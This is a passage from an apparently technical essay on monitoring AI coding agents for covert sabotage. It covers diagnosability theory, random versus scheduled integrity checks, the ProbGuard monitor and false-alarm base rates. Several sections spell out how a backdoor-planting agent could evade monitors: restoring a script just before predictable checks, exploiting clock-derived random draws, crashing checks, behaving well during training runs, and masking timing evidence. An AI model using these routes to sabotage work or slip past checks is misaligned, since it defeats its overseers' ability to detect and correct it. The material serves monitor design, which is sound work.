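A-diagnosability is hard to check for the same reason opacity is. The test must determine whether some future log would rule out every honest run. To do this, it pairs the agent's state with the set of honest states that fit the log, and there are exponentially many such sets. A run eventually enters a group of these pairs that it can never leave. The system is not A-diagnosable if, in some reachable group of this kind, the agent has committed *f* and the set of honest states is not empty.

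Researchers thought they had a polynomial-time algorithm for testing stochastic diagnosability until Bertrand and colleagues found an error in it in 2014. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrects the published algorithms and likewise classifies the problem as PSPACE-hard. Masopust and Yin show that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for a system made of many components, so no algorithm can solve it in general using only polynomial memory. If the log records every event that components share, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

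AA-diagnosability asks for less than A-diagnosability and yet is easier to check, because pairs of states are enough. Lefaucheux, in *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems*, explains the method, which relies on a distance between two states. Let *x* be a state of a tampered agent, *y* a state of an honest one, and *E* any set of future logs. The distance is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = max over *E* of [ Pr(*E* from *x*) − Pr(*E* from *y*) ].

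If a monitor raises the alarm on exactly the logs in *E*, the first term is its detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. The distance is therefore the largest gap between these rates that any monitor could achieve from that point on. In the password example, the distance is 0 because copying changes nothing that follows. In the *fast* and *slow* example, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for a single build and 1 over an unlimited number of builds.

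AA-diagnosability fails exactly when one log can lead to both *x* and *y*, their distance is below 1, and *y* belongs to a group of honest states that the agent never leaves. An earlier algorithm checks in polynomial time whether a distance is 1, so the whole test takes polynomial time. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2016) proves the condition and the polynomial bound, and also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a fixed error rate is achievable. A team can therefore find out whether errors can be made as rare as it likes, but may not be able to find out whether they can be kept to 1%.

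The last two rows of the table differ only in whether *N* comes before or after *s*. The order makes no difference for A-diagnosability, but it can for AA-diagnosability, because a harmful run may begin with misleading evidence. Suppose an agent that will commit sabotage logs *slow* three times in four even before the act. By chance it might first log 100 *fast* entries in a row, and the monitor would then need about 200 more builds just to cancel them. Longer misleading beginnings are possible, so no fixed waiting time is long enough for all of them.

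Thorsley and colleagues' formula requires a single wait *N* that works for every run, whereas Haddad's version lets the wait depend on the run. This difference may explain why *Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) seems to contradict the polynomial result. Anyone using a test for AA-diagnosability should check which version it decides.

If the system isn't diagnosable, a controller that blocks some of the agent's events might make it so, as in the case without probabilities. Deciding whether a suitable controller exists is EXPTIME-complete for both A- and AA-diagnosability. For A-diagnosability, Haddad adds the condition that the controlled system must have some chance of never committing the harmful act. A team would surely want this condition, because otherwise a controller could make alarms reliable by forcing sabotage in every run.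 However, adding it makes the problem undecidable.

### Random checks and scheduled checks

Checking each round with probability 0.2 requires the same number of checks on average as checking every fifth round. The fixed schedule skips at most four rounds in a row, so by the earlier formula for forced checks it guarantees detection within 19 events. With random checks, 19 events is only the average delay, and the probability of detecting a lasting backdoor within that many events is 67%.

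The schedule's advantages over random checks depend on the agent being unable to remove the evidence. If the agent has the unlogged restoring event *r* and knows the schedule, it can tamper just after one check, leave the backdoor in place for four rounds, and restore the script just before the next check. It can repeat this forever without detection. Random checks that the agent cannot foresee would detect the backdoor during those four rounds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, each time.

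| | Random, probability 0.2 | Every fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting backdoor, detected within 19 events | 67% | 100% |
| Lasting backdoor, detected within 55 events | 95.6% | 100% |
| Backdoor removed after four rounds, agent knows the method but not the draws | 59% | 0% |
| Longest possible delay for a lasting backdoor | unlimited | 19 events |

Predicting a fixed schedule does not help an agent that has to leave the backdoor in place, because the bound of 19 already covers the worst moment to tamper. Random checks are much weaker if the agent can predict the draws, for instance because the software computes them from the clock. In 1,000 rounds, the longest series of skips is typically around 25. An agent that waited for that series would have about 100 events before the next check, five times as many as under the schedule. Under either method, an agent that can predict the checks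 could also restore the script before each one.

A team can combine the methods by checking each round with probability 0.17 and forcing a check after nine skips in a row. It still runs about one check every five rounds, and a lasting backdoor is guaranteed to be detected within 39 events. An agent that removes its backdoor before checks can foresee only the forced ones, so it still faces a 17% chance of a check in each of the remaining rounds. An agent that can do its damage and restore the script within a single round still escapes both methods.

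### Whose choices the probabilities describe

In the version where the coding agent decides whether to run the check, suppose it ran the check in 20% of rounds in past transcripts. Assigning probability 0.2 to the arrow for running the check gives the same automaton as the monitor's random draw, so it is also A-diagnosable, with the same 95.6% chance of detection within 55 events. But the 20% comes from rounds in which the agent had no backdoor to hide, and an agent that has planted one can skip the check every time.

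When the monitor makes the draws itself, the calculation holds for every strategy the agent might follow. Each draw selects the check with probability 0.2, regardless of what the agent has seen or does next. If the agent chooses to leave a backdoor in place for *k* draws, the backdoor escapes detection with probability 0.8^*k*.

This requires two conditions. The agent must not be able to predict a draw before it has to act, so the random numbers should come from a machine it cannot read. It also must not be able to influence the draw or its consequences, for example by crashing the check, ending its session when the check begins, or moving its work to a kind of session that the software never selects. Both conditions concern the surrounding system, and a modeller can verify them in the same way as a file permission.

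The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's AI supervisor, which sampled at least 10% of code edits and shell commands. If each action independently had a 10% chance of selection, the supervisor would examine at least one of any 29 consecutive actions with probability 95%. Because it then reads everything earlier in the trajectory, it would see a harmful act within 29 actions with the same probability. It might still fail to recognise the act, perhaps because of how the agent had disguised it.

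The cautious model therefore assigns probabilities only to the monitor's draws and to physical processes such as network losses, and leaves the agent's choices as transitions without probabilities. The team then calculates the chance of detection against the agent's best strategy. In the *fast* and *slow* example, an agent that can add or remove delays can make tampered builds slow exactly a quarter of the time, as honest builds are. The distance between honest and tampered logs then falls from 1 to 0, so the logs provide no evidence of tampering.

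Some monitors for AI agents rely on learned probabilities. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one, ProbGuard, that is designed to predict unsafe behaviour. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state is described by a few true-or-false statements, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. Of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, 31 ended with the stove on, which gives that transition a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

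While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent, after ProbGuard had learned from 30 runs of each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
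|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent preserved four fifths of the completed tasks and cut unsafe behaviour by about two thirds.

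ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving system, which does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe drives. In three scenarios, however, the warning came less than a second ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive.

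Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. For the driving system, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would bring the estimated probability within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. More runs would not help against a strategic agent, because the calculation is valid only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. An agent that behaved well during those runs would make the dangerous transitions look rare.

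ProbGuard adds one to every transition count, so transitions that the modeller allows but nobody has observed still get a small probability. With 184 observed steps and four permitted transitions, each unobserved transition gets 1/188, or about 0.5%. That figure comes from the counting rule and is not evidence of what the agent would do if it had a reason to make that transition.

This matters much less for accidents. A household agent that forgets to turn off the stove isn't timing its mistakes to avoid detection, so its past mistakes are reasonable evidence about its future ones. ProbGuard's unsafe states are also visible when they occur, whereas a monitor for covert sabotage has to infer from the log whether sabotage it couldn't observe has already happened.

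### How many alarms are real

The diagnoser raises an alarm only when the observations prove sabotage, so it never flags an honest agent whose behavior its automaton covers. An AI model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage can flag honest agents, and when sabotage is rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is very accurate.

Let *π* be the share of sessions that contain sabotage, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

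*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*).

Suppose the monitor detects 95% of sabotaged sessions and flags 0.1% of honest ones, almost the same rates as the monitor that counts slow builds. If one session in a million contains sabotage, a million sessions produce about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. About one alarm in 1,050 is real, so at ten minutes an alarm, a team would spend roughly 175 hours investigating for each sabotaged session it caught. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. To make half the alarms real, the monitor would have to flag only about one honest session in a million.

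According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, the supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, other AI models filtered them, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. The alerts concerned many kinds of suspicious behaviour, and we can't tell from the total how many were false. If the imaginary monitor had raised 10,000 alerts, nine or ten would be real, and 20 transcripts picked at random would include a real one only about 2% of the time, so the researcher's chance of reading a real one would depend almost entirely on the filter.

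False alarms increase with the number of transcripts searched. Anthropic's scan for unauthorised access to outside systems covered about 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 481,000 of them even if none involved such access.

Using the figure of one in a million also assumes that sabotage is spread evenly over sessions and models. Copies of one AI model share the same dispositions, so sabotage may instead be concentrated in particular models. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model commits sabotage in one session in 10,000, and a 99% chance that it never does. The average is still one in a million. But if the model is a saboteur, about one alarm in 12 is real, and a researcher who reads 20 random alarms and can recognise sabotage has an 84% chance of finding a case. Reading a small sample is therefore a fairly good way to learn whether a model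 commits sabotage repeatedly, though a poor way to catch isolated acts. This supports Anthropic's argument that one discovery would lead to a search for the rest.

More evidence about the same session can also overcome a low starting probability. In the *fast* and *slow* example, where half the agents are saboteurs, tampering is more than 95% likely once the log has three more *slow* entries than *fast* ones. If only one agent in a million is a saboteur, reaching the same 95% threshold requires a lead of 16, which a tampering agent reaches after about 32 builds on average.

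A second monitor can reduce false alarms faster. If it is as accurate as the first and errs independently, it would cut the 10,000 alarms to about 19, nine of them real, which is few enough for a researcher to read. But two AI models that read the same transcript are unlikely to err independently, because an odd but harmless passage that misleads one may also mislead the other. An integrity check errs for different reasons, such as a compiler update, so it makes a better second monitor than another AI model.
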